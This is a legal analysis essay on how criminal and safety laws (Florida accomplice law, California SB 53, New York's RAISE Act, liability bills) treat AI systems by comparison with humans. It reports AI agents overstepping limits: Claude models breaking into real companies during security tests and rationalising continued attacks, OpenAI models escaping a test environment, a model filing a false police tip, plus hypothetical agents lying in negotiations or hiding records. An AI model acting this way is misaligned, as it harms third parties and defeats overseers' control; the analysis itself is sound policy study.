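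Under Florida's accomplice statute, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Principal in first degree* (2011), anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits or attempts it. Uthmeier paraphrased this provision when he announced the criminal investigation. The statute does not mention the helper's state of mind, but Florida's courts require more than the act of helping.

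The standard jury instruction, quoted in Justia's *ORINTHID JABBAR HAYES, v. STATE OF FLORIDA*, requires that the helper had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was meant to assist or encourage the crime and did so. In *Hanks v. State* (2010), the Florida District Courts of Appeal ordered a new trial for a man convicted of aggravated battery because the facts did not support giving the jury this instruction. An older version, in a 1970 case from the Florida District Courts of Appeal, was looser and referred to knowing the other person's intent as an alternative to sharing it.

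In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026), a criminal defence specialist, discusses *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case decided on the difference between knowing about a crime and wanting it to happen. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He charged them the same as everyone else and gave them no special help. The court held that his knowledge did not make him a participant in their crimes. However, those crimes were minor, and the court left open whether knowledge might be enough for a serious one.

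### A librarian, a shop assistant and a friend

In his statement, Uthmeier assumes that a person who gave ChatGPT's answers would have had the required intent, but that depends on which person the court imagines.

Suppose a man planning an attack phones a library on three different days. One librarian tells him when a public building is busiest, another answers a question about firearms, and a third finds newspaper coverage of an earlier attack. All three have helped him, but none is an accomplice because none knows what he is planning.

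Suppose he tells a shop assistant about his plan and she then sells him what he asks for. The prosecutor must still prove that she consciously intended the attack to happen, and she might reply that she only wanted the sale or thought he was joking. A jury could, but would not have to, reject that explanation and infer that she intended to help him kill, because few people who took such a plan seriously would make the sale unless they wanted it to succeed.

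A friend who has talked with him every evening for months may never have heard him state the plan, but remembers his grievances, his admiration for earlier killers and his previous questions. When he asks about crowds, the friend can hardly mistake this for idle curiosity. If the friend understands and gives advice tailored to the plan, the case against the friend may be as strong as the case against the shop assistant. If the friend fails to make the connection, he has been foolish, but foolishness alone does not make him an accomplice.

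The same chatbot could resemble any of these people, depending on how someone uses it and what information the model receives.

| Imagined helper | What the helper knows | Accomplice under Florida's test? | When a chatbot is similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | One harmless-looking question | No | Each question arrives in a new chat without earlier ones |
| Shop assistant | The plan, because the customer states it | Only if the jury infers that she wanted the crime to happen | The user states the plan in the current chat |
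| Friend | A pattern built up over months | Only if he understood the pattern and intended to help | A long chat or a memory feature supplies the earlier material |

Memory is therefore important evidence. Florida's complaint describes a ChatGPT memory feature, introduced in 2024 and on by default, that uses past conversations to tailor answers. Investigators would need to find out whether it was on for the accused man's account and what it gave the model before each answer. A log on OpenAI's servers does not show that the model had access to the whole history. If the man asked all his questions in one conversation, the model could have received them together even without the memory feature.

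The content of the answers matters too. A general answer about opening hours is closer to the librarian's help, while an answer that connects several earlier questions or includes a next step the user didn't ask for is closer to the friend's. If an automated safety filter flagged the conversation as dangerous, that would suggest the system could detect the pattern, but not that any employee knew about it.

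OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers from public sources, which makes it sound like the librarian. Uthmeier describes conversations so extensive and specific that they should have raised an alarm, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). His description is closer to the friend. The dispute isn't settled by the fact that the answers were public, because a person can help a burglar by telling him when a shop closes even if the hours are on the door. But it is easier to believe that someone who repeats public information meant no harm.

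Uthmeier also argued that the questions should have led to a warning to the police (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). The comparison with a human gives this argument little support, because American law generally does not require ordinary people to report a crime that someone else is planning, although it imposes special duties on some professionals. A legislature could require chatbot companies to report threats, but it would have to write that duty into law directly and decide how certain a company must be before giving the police a private conversation.

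### Why the chatbot's answers do not settle the company's guilt

ChatGPT cannot be a defendant, even if a friend who gave the same answers would be guilty of murder. Sheppard thinks a person in its place would be an accomplice, but argues that software has no desire for the user to succeed and so lacks the guilty mind the law requires. She suggests allowing prosecution based on a "functional equivalent" of that state of mind when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still gives answers that clearly help. She leaves open who would be punished.

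OpenAI can be a defendant, but a prosecutor would have to prove the case against the company separately. American courts usually convict a corporation for a crime committed by a human employee. The employee must have the required state of mind and commit the crime while doing his job, at least partly to benefit the company. In *New York Central*, that employee was an assistant traffic manager who had taken part in paying illegal rebates to favoured customers.

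This rule is a poor fit for an answer that no employee saw. The engineers who trained the model had never heard of the user and were trying to build a useful product. The company may have known that some users ask about violence, and different employees may have known different facts about the risk. But even if a court combined everything they knew, it would be evidence that the company knew about the risk, not that it consciously intended this attack to happen.

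The company might escape conviction even if a human had written the answers. Suppose an adviser on a company's paid advice line helps a caller who is obviously planning a murder. If the adviser wants the murder to happen, he is an accomplice, but he is probably not acting to benefit his employer. If he only wants to keep a paying customer happy, he is acting for his employer but lacks the intent Florida requires of an accomplice. The company would be guilty only if he had both motives, which would be unusual.

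Uthmeier's investigators are looking for evidence about people at OpenAI. They demanded the company's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes, organisation charts for three dates, and a list of employees working on ChatGPT. In September, Uthmeier said his office was examining what executives knew and what they intended with particular designs. Such evidence could support a case against the company, but the statement that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person is no substitute for that evidence.

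### What would make a company guilty under existing law

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two federal prosecutions to show what kind of evidence matters. According to the indictment of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, staff edited advertisements to hide what customers were buying and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from officials. It gave the pharmacies the same service as other customers, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial without explanation.

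These cases suggest that a prosecutor should look at how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had designed its business to serve them. A chatbot's answer may be as specific as the help Backpage's staff gave, but no one at the AI company chose to give it. On the other two factors, a general-purpose chatbot is much more like FedEx's delivery service. That comparison would not hold for a company that deliberately removed safeguards to attract criminals.

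The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists' use of social media. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and held that merely providing a generally available service was not enough. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that developers who have no criminal intent generally should not be responsible when other people misuse their neutral tools. He was speaking about digital assets, and the department's policy does not bind Florida's prosecutors, but his reasoning would apply to chatbots too.

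A prosecutor could also accuse the company of being reckless or negligent itself, rather than of being the gunman's accomplice. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. The prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company wanted the attack.

Two older cases show how hard it could still be to convict. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire involving a Pinto. Prosecutors said Ford knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous, but the jury acquitted the company. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), by contrast, the defendant had ignored repeated warnings about her dogs, which had been out of control or threatening in about 30 incidents before they killed a neighbour. California's highest court held that a person can be guilty of murder if she knows her conduct endangers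 life and consciously disregards the danger.

A comparable case against an AI company might involve repeated, credible reports that its chatbot was helping people plan attacks, and executives who rejected a safeguard that would have worked. General awareness that someone might misuse a chatbot would be much weaker evidence. Even with the stronger evidence, the company could argue that the gunman's deliberate choice, not the chatbot's design, caused the deaths. A prosecutor would need to show that a different answer, a refusal, or an alert would probably have changed the outcome, which is difficult if the gunman could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

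### The case for Uthmeier's proposal

Uthmeier argues that a company that designs a chatbot, trains it and charges a subscription for it is "not a bystander" when the chatbot takes part in a crime. The Capitolist reports his view that prosecutors can charge the corporation behind a chatbot, though not the chatbot itself.

The best argument for a new law is that existing law depends on finding an employee with a guilty mind. A human adviser who recognised a murder plan could refuse to help or call the police, and could be prosecuted for helping. If a company replaces its advisers with software, no one may be in that position, even though the company still controls the software and profits from it. A law that applied directly to the company would give it a stronger reason to improve safeguards before someone dies.

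The proposed penalties also suit a corporation. As Uthmeier said, nobody can jail a company, but a monitor could check whether it had fixed a dangerous design, and payments could compensate victims. However, civil law can do much of this without a criminal conviction. The order he requested in September would restrict how OpenAI develops its models, and the widow of one of the victims has already sued the company. Supporters of the proposal therefore need to explain why criminal punishment is also necessary.

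### Intent, speech and fair notice

The most important missing detail is what a company must know or intend to be guilty. If the law required conscious intent to help with the particular crime, it would add little to the present rule. If it required no guilty state of mind, a court could convict a company that had tested its chatbot carefully but failed to anticipate an unusually deceptive user.

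A better rule would punish a company for knowingly ignoring a specific and serious danger when it had a practical way to reduce it. The rule would apply if an executive read reports that the chatbot was helping users plan attacks and cancelled the fix to save money. It would not apply to every harmful answer that gets past a reasonable safety system. The offence would be the company's own decision, so a court would not have to decide whether a human who gave the chatbot's answers would be guilty of murder.

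The choice of mental element also affects whether the law would survive a free-speech challenge. Chatbot answers are words, and people such as novelists and security guards might have lawful reasons to ask the same questions about weapons, crowds or past attacks that a killer would ask. The Constitution does not protect all speech that helps crime, but courts have relied heavily on intent to separate criminal help from lawful information.

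In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), for example, a federal appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help murderers. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration after interpreting it to cover only purposeful solicitation and help. A Florida law that punished companies for factual answers without requiring intent would be much harder to defend. It could also lead companies to refuse the novelist and the security guard.

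A criminal law must also give people fair notice of what it prohibits. Uthmeier wants to punish companies whose systems "participate" in crimes, but that word could cover anything from explaining a building's opening hours to proposing a target. A bill could limit the offence to listed violent crimes and to substantial help given after the user has revealed a plan. It would also need to specify whether a plan counts as revealed if the evidence is scattered across months of conversations. Otherwise, a company that adds a memory feature might not know whether the law will treat its chatbot's answers as ordinary information or as help with a revealed plan.

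## Autonomous agents: crimes as a threshold for safety duties

Uthmeier's proposal would punish a company after its AI system had taken part in a crime. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the comparison with a human earlier, to identify the disasters that developers of the most powerful models must plan for. A developer breaks these laws by, for example, failing to publish a safety plan, ignoring its own plan or not reporting certain incidents. Neither law makes a developer liable for a crime its model commits.

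Suppose a developer is testing a model that can manage a company's finances without supervision. In a simulation, the model covers a shortfall by taking money from a pension fund and sending the savers false statements. The developer has to consider whether a person who did the same would be committing theft, whether anyone would be supervising the model, and how much money could be lost in a single incident. It doesn't have to work out whether the model intended to steal. SB 53 covers the risk if customers will use the model to manage funds of $3 billion, but not if the largest fund holds $700 million, even though the model would behave the same way.

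A large developer that faces a covered risk must explain in its published plan how it assesses and reduces such risks, and summarise its assessment when it releases the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) calls this "a very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards. The developer could therefore release the model despite a covered risk, as long as it followed its own plan and described that risk honestly.

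### Three versions of the threshold

The earliest version was California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It was much stricter than its successors because it would have required developers to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

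Newsom signed *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law's human-equivalence clause is part of its definition of "catastrophic risk".

The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 referred broadly to crimes in the state's penal law, as SB 1047 had. It set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 replaced that definition with California's, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

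The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that date, and on 17 November New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). A federal challenge is possible, since a December 2025 executive order by President Trump suggests several ways of attacking state AI laws. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

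| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes that count | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense | The same |
| Cyberattacks | Those on critical infrastructure | Any | Any |
| Human supervision | "Limited" | "No meaningful" supervision | The same |
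| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage above $1 billion | The same |
| Catch-all for comparable harms | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also cover two dangers that involve no comparison with a human: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

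### An open or a closed list of crimes

SB 1047 covered nearly every serious offence in the criminal code, so a developer would have had to consider arson, kidnapping, bribery, perjury and hundreds of other crimes, including some it might not have known about. The four crimes in SB 53 are familiar, and a developer can design a test for each. A closed list also avoids most of the disputes that come with incorporating a whole criminal code.

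But even a short list leaves some uncertainty. New York copied California's wording, although the two states define these crimes differently. In California, a punch that misses can be an assault, while New York normally requires an injury and calls ordinary theft "larceny" in its penal law. These differences will seldom matter, because the harm has to be so great.

The omissions are more serious. Suppose an AI agent running a chemical works ignores several gas alarms because stopping production would mean missing its target, and 60 neighbours die. A human operator who did this might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which in California can rest on gross negligence. He would be guilty of murder only if he knew he was endangering life and carried on regardless. SB 1047 would have covered both crimes, but SB 53 lists only murder. The human-equivalence clause therefore covers this danger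 only if a human operator's conduct would count as callous rather than careless, a fine distinction of the kind a threshold clause is supposed to avoid.

Price-fixing is also missing, although it could easily cost customers more than $1 billion. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business, despite having earlier described the practice as unethical. SB 1047 might not have covered price-fixing either, because it referred only to the Penal Code and California's main antitrust law is in a different code. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave out fraud that destroys share value, since they don't count a loss in the value of equity as damage.

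An earlier draft of SB 1047 contained a sensible compromise. It covered conduct that would be "a serious or violent felony" if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". California law already lists the felonies in those two categories, which include arson and kidnapping, so developers would have had a definite list to work from, and a much fuller one than SB 53 provides. The reference to the mental state was also useful, because it made clear that the imagined person should be assumed to have a guilty mind. SB 53 doesn't specify this, but its clause would make little sense otherwise, because whether a death counts as murder depends on the killer's state of mind.

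### The break-ins at real companies

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September it added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target on a supposedly closed network. The network was open to the internet because someone had set it up wrongly.

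The models behaved differently once they were outside. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional one. The model copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake.

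A person who did these things could face charges under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act's best-known offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and other provisions cover damage. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly have committed a crime, but that the question is harder when an AI agent does it.

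The mental element makes this threshold harder to apply. Suppose an employer tells a security tester that he is attacking a sealed practice network. If he honestly believes this, he doesn't intend to enter anyone's computer without permission. A second tester, who knows the company is real but thinks it has agreed to the test, may also lack the required intent, however careless he has been. A third notices many signs that the network is real and carries on, remarking that his next step will work either way. He is at least reckless. A jury might even treat him as knowing the truth if he thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

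Mythos 5 resembles the third tester. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for the attack. Anthropic's researchers then replayed the run with stronger evidence that the network was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and regrets making strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what it wrote.

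None of this makes Anthropic guilty of computer crime, because nothing in its account suggests that any employee intended the models to attack outsiders. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's liability under the Act in such cases as an open question. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect civil claims to rest mainly on negligence.

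#### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 counts any cyberattack, so the mental element doesn't exclude the break-ins, and there is no need to imagine a human attacker. Supervision doesn't exclude them either, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human taking part. The break-ins fall short because they caused too little harm. Nobody died, and nothing Anthropic has reported suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

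SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what could happen, so a developer might still have to consider a small break-in. Malicious software in a popular repository could spread much further next time, and a developer that considered this a foreseeable and material risk would have to address it in its next assessment. But the duty to report a "critical safety incident" mostly applies only after serious harm. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone tampering with or stealing one. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the break-ins.

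In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. When the public broadcaster KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine a foreign state doing the same deliberately, he said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". The comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but it assumes hostile intent, which may have been absent in the actual incident.

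SB 1047 would have been more likely to require a report on incidents like these. Even if nobody was hurt, its reporting duty covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, a model acting on its own initiative or a serious failure of technical controls. Early drafts of SB 53 were also broader. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the restriction to actual harm among the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents.

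This was probably a mistake. A high threshold is reasonable for deciding which dangers belong in a safety plan, because a developer can't cover every petty crime. Incident reports, however, are most useful when a model has done something alarming but caused little damage, and the authorities still have time to respond. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a related gap in the UK, where the main computer-crime statute dates from 1990. The firm raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm.

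### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On one of the pages, the Philadelphia police asked the public for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description in the area", but left the name and contact fields blank (Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)).

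Section 4906 of Pennsylvania's criminal code makes it a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none. A man who sent this message without ever having been to Philadelphia would almost certainly be guilty. The prosecutor wouldn't have to show that he wanted to mislead the detectives or that anyone wasted time on the tip. His best defence would be that he thought he was filling in a practice form that nobody would read.

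The model had not seen anyone in Philadelphia, and a court could easily presume that it "knew" this. It is harder to tell whether the model was treating the form as real. Its instructions were to make up tasks and perform them, so it may have produced a plausible tip much as a web designer types an invented address to test a page. A court might be able to tell from the records whether this is the more likely explanation. No human had the guilty knowledge, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

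Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. The tip is therefore far below the threshold for harm in SB 53. The conduct doesn't fit the definition either, because making a false report isn't one of the four crimes and using a public form in the ordinary way isn't a cyberattack. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the law may not apply to it.

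SB 53's closed list of crimes would matter if the harm were greater. Suppose an unsupervised agent sent the police a false report of a gunman at a stadium, and 60 people died in the rush to leave. The harm would be large enough for SB 53, but its list doesn't include the crime. SB 1047 would probably have covered the case, since California's Penal Code punishes knowingly false emergency reports, in some cases as a felony when someone dies.

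Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, eleven weeks after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A better rule for cases like this would require a developer to promptly tell the affected person or agency whenever it discovers that its model has done something to them that would be a crime if a human did it knowingly. This would produce some trivial notices. But the police could have discarded a false lead without a catastrophe having to happen first, and nobody would have had to decide whether the model had a guilty mind.

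### Agents that refuse to break the law

Threshold clauses specify which dangers developers should study. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors go further and want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law. Suppose a guest at an Ohio hotel falls from a balcony and sues. The manager tells the hotel's AI agent to delete the repair records, which show that the railing was loose. A human clerk might refuse because she thinks it is wrong or fears going to prison for tampering with evidence. An agent whose only aim is to follow instructions would delete the records.

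O'Keefe and his colleagues call an agent like this an "AI henchman". They worry most about governments. Officials who want to do something illegal have usually needed the cooperation of many subordinates, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. If agents replace those subordinates, this protection disappears. *Law-Following AI* therefore proposes that agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The agent would refuse to delete the records even if the manager insisted.

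Older proposals of this kind involved translating legal rules into computer code, which is practical only for a few precise rules, such as speed limits. Today's language models can read a statute in ordinary English and apply it to a plan, so a developer could train an agent to check its planned actions against the law. O'Keefe and his colleagues would start with core parts of criminal and constitutional law, so the agent wouldn't need to know every local by-law.

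#### Actual duties and imagined ones

The hotel's agent could refuse to delete the records for either of two legal reasons. Under the human-equivalence technique, it refuses because a person who deleted them would be committing a crime. Under O'Keefe's Actual Approach, it refuses because Ohio law would forbid the agent itself from deleting them. Kolt describes the same choice and cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples of the human-equivalence technique.

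The choice doesn't affect how the agent should handle the balcony records, so a developer can build a law-following agent without waiting for legislators to give it duties. The choice matters when human law protects the wrongdoer. Suppose the agent has already deleted the records, and an investigator asks what happened. A clerk in the same position could stay silent, because the Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. An agent that copied the clerk's legal position would also be entitled to stay silent, which would be absurd. A legislature that gave agents their own duties could require them to answer.

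Giving agents actual duties would require some way to make them comply. Kolt compares two traditions in legal philosophy. In one, which he illustrates with Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", people obey the law because they fear punishment. An authority could threaten to disable an agent or confiscate its assets, but Kolt doubts this would work. Developers may not want to build agents that respond to such threats, very capable agents might be impossible to switch off, and an agent's motives may be so unlike a person's that the threats have no effect.

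The other tradition comes from H. L. A. Hart, who argued that in a healthy legal system people treat the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. Kolt thinks an agent with this attitude would be more likely to respect a law's purpose. Without it, the hotel's agent might refuse to delete the records but move them to a folder that the company empties every Friday. Kolt admits that nobody knows how to reliably give an agent this attitude, or how to distinguish it from behaviour that merely looks compliant.

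#### Unclear and conflicting laws

Many instructions are not clearly legal or illegal. Suppose the guest has fallen but has not sued, and the manager tells the agent to delete all repair records more than five years old. This could be ordinary housekeeping or an attempt to destroy evidence. Under Ohio's statute, whether the deletion is a crime depends partly on whether the person knows that a case is likely and wants to keep the records out of it. An agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would be useless for much office work. It could instead ask the company's lawyer before deleting anything, as a sensible clerk would. That works well when waiting does little harm, as it does here, but not when the agent has to act at once.

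Sometimes every option is illegal. Suppose the railing came from the company's hotel in Paris, and an American court orders the company to produce the French repair records. A French statute makes it a crime to hand over certain business documents for use in foreign lawsuits, except through official channels. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that this statute did not prevent American courts from ordering companies to produce such evidence. The agent may break French law by sending the records, but the company disobeys the American court if the agent does nothing. A rule against illegal acts can't resolve this conflict, so a human at the company will have to decide which risk to take.

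The example also shows why it matters whose law applies. A clerk in Ohio has to follow Ohio's criminal law because she works there, but the agent may run on servers in Virginia, take instructions from a manager in Ohio and delete files in Paris. Comparing the agent to a human doesn't determine where the imagined human is. A legislature could choose, for example, the place where the deployer does business or where the harm occurs, but other countries might choose differently.

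#### Disobedience

The law sometimes allows people to break its ordinary rules. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive. A law-following agent would therefore have to learn the defences as well as the offences, or it would refuse to unlock a private door for someone escaping a fire.

Unjust laws are a deeper problem. Suppose a government makes it a crime for hotels to give rooms to members of a religious minority. A human receptionist might register a family under another name, but an agent that never broke the criminal law would send them away. Kolt raises a similar concern that agents enforcing the law could make it much harder to resist oppressive rules or even to challenge them in court. Limiting the agent's duties to core criminal law helps in a country whose criminal law is broadly decent, but an oppressive government can put its worst commands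 in the criminal code. A short list of forbidden acts, such as killing, stealing and destroying evidence, would be safer than a general duty to obey the law. A closed list makes SB 53 a weak basis for reporting incidents, but it is more attractive here.

Kolt also points out that agents may help write the rules that apply to them. An agent that drafts financial regulations could make them more lenient for transactions by agents. This issue already arises with the documents that companies use to shape their models' behaviour, since several Claude models contributed to the "constitution" that guides Claude. Kolt notes that the version published in January 2026 did not include obeying the law among its absolute constraints. He suggests that governments could require such documents to include it.

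### Whether agents obey the law in tests

Kolt reports that researchers have built tests of whether agents trade on inside information, merge companies before regulators allow it, write deceptive marketing or infringe copyright. In some cases, telling the agent to comply with the law improved its behaviour. That is encouraging, because a deployer could easily add such an instruction.

Anthropic's attempts to recreate the 2026 break-ins are less reassuring. In one simulated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after their output correctly identified the environment as simulated. The result may therefore not predict what they would do to a real company. Kolt considers this a general weakness of legal tests, and adds that a very capable agent might break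 the law in ways its examiners can't detect.

The replays of Opus 4.7's attack suggest that the model needed an instruction to find out whether the target company had agreed to the attack, as well as one to obey the law. In the original runs, it almost never questioned whether it had permission. When researchers added clues that the company had not authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An instruction to obey the law might not have stopped it on its own, because attacking a company that has agreed to a security test is legal.

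## Who answers: developers, deployers and users

SB 53 can address the developer because nobody else can write the developer's safety plan. It is harder to decide who should be liable once an AI agent has harmed someone. When a person commits fraud, the victim can sue the person who lied. A human-equivalence clause can establish that an AI system did what would be fraud in a person, but the system has no money and is not a legal person, so the clause must also name someone to pay.

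Suppose a chain of kitchen shops licenses a language model and builds an agent on it to buy stock at the lowest possible price. A small pottery offers the agent 10,000 mugs at $8 each. The agent replies that another supplier has offered the same mugs for $6. No such offer exists, and nobody at the chain sees the message. The pottery lowers its price to $6 to keep the order and loses $20,000.

A human buyer who told this lie would probably have committed fraud. Understating what you are willing to pay is ordinary haggling, but whether a rival offer exists is a matter of fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), Massachusetts's highest court let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a higher offer for the premises. The pottery could sue a human buyer and his employer, but when software does the buying, it can sue only companies, and none of their employees told the lie.

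### Three ways to name the payer

New York's licensing bill would hold the company that offers the chatbot responsible. The 2025 text, New York State Senate's *S. 7263*, defines this company as whoever "owns, operates or deploys" the chatbot and excludes outside developers that license the technology to it. Rhode Island's H 8052 would hold the developer responsible unless a user or intermediary intended the wrong or caused it through negligence. Florida's proposed criminal penalties would extend to any company with practical control over the system.

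The New York bill covers only licensed professions, so the table imagines a fraud law that chose its payer in the same way.

| | The chain was careful | The chain ignored complaints about earlier lies | A manager told the agent to invent the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's choice (2025) | The chain, unless "permit" requires knowledge | The chain | The chain |
| Rhode Island's H 8052 | The developer | Not the developer; perhaps the chain under ordinary law | Not the developer; the chain for ordinary fraud |
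| Florida's proposal | Unclear, because no bill text defines the required state of mind | Perhaps the chain, the developer or both | The chain, and perhaps the developer |

Rhode Island's choice has an odd result when the chain was careful, because the developer pays the pottery $20,000 while the chain keeps the $20,000 it saved on the mugs. Contract law might let the pottery cancel the sale, since it can allow this even for an innocent misstatement, but cancelling is difficult once the chain has resold the mugs.

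Senator Gu, one of the bill's sponsors, said the 2025 version dealt with harm "that the user never intended" and would give developers a reason to build safe systems, according to What's Up Newp (2025). That reasoning fits the woman giving away her piano, who gained nothing from the agent's lie and could not have inspected the model. It is less persuasive for a business that saves money by deploying an agent, as it intended.

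New York's choice has the opposite weakness. If the model tends to invent rival offers, every shop that uses it could face claims while the developer owes the victims nothing. The shops could ask the developer to reimburse them, and Perkins Coie advises companies to settle this in their contracts despite the exemption. But a small chain may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

"Practical control" doesn't clearly identify one company either. The chain writes the agent's instructions and decides which messages need approval. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change its behaviour or cut off access. Both have practical control, so a Florida bill would need to specify whether either kind is enough.

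### Barring the argument that the AI acted alone

Whichever company the law holds responsible may argue that the software made its own decision. California's AB 316 bars that defense in civil cases. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The law covers all three roles but does not set out how to divide liability among them. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, report that the governor signed it on 13 October 2025 and stress that it is narrow and does not create strict liability.

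The bill's official analysis, the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had yet tested the argument. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a supporter, did not want to wait for the courts, complaining that they had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

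The analysis also shows how much a victim must still prove. In its example, a company that makes navigation software for driverless cars skips recommended tests to save money. A car reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. She has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injuries. The company may reply that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override, which could reduce what it owes. AB 316 bars it from arguing that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause. But if the company had tested the software properly, her negligence claim would probably fail.

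TechNet, which also opposed H 8052, argued that AB 316 risked creating strict liability by excluding arguments about foreseeability and user error. That claim is hard to reconcile with the law's text, which expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A better criticism is that the law may change little. A company barred from arguing that the agent decided by itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and a jury may find the two arguments hard to tell apart.

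AB 316 would help the pottery even less than it would help the pedestrian, because a fraud claim depends on the chain's own state of mind. If no employee knew about the message, the claim is likely to fail even if the chain offers no defence.

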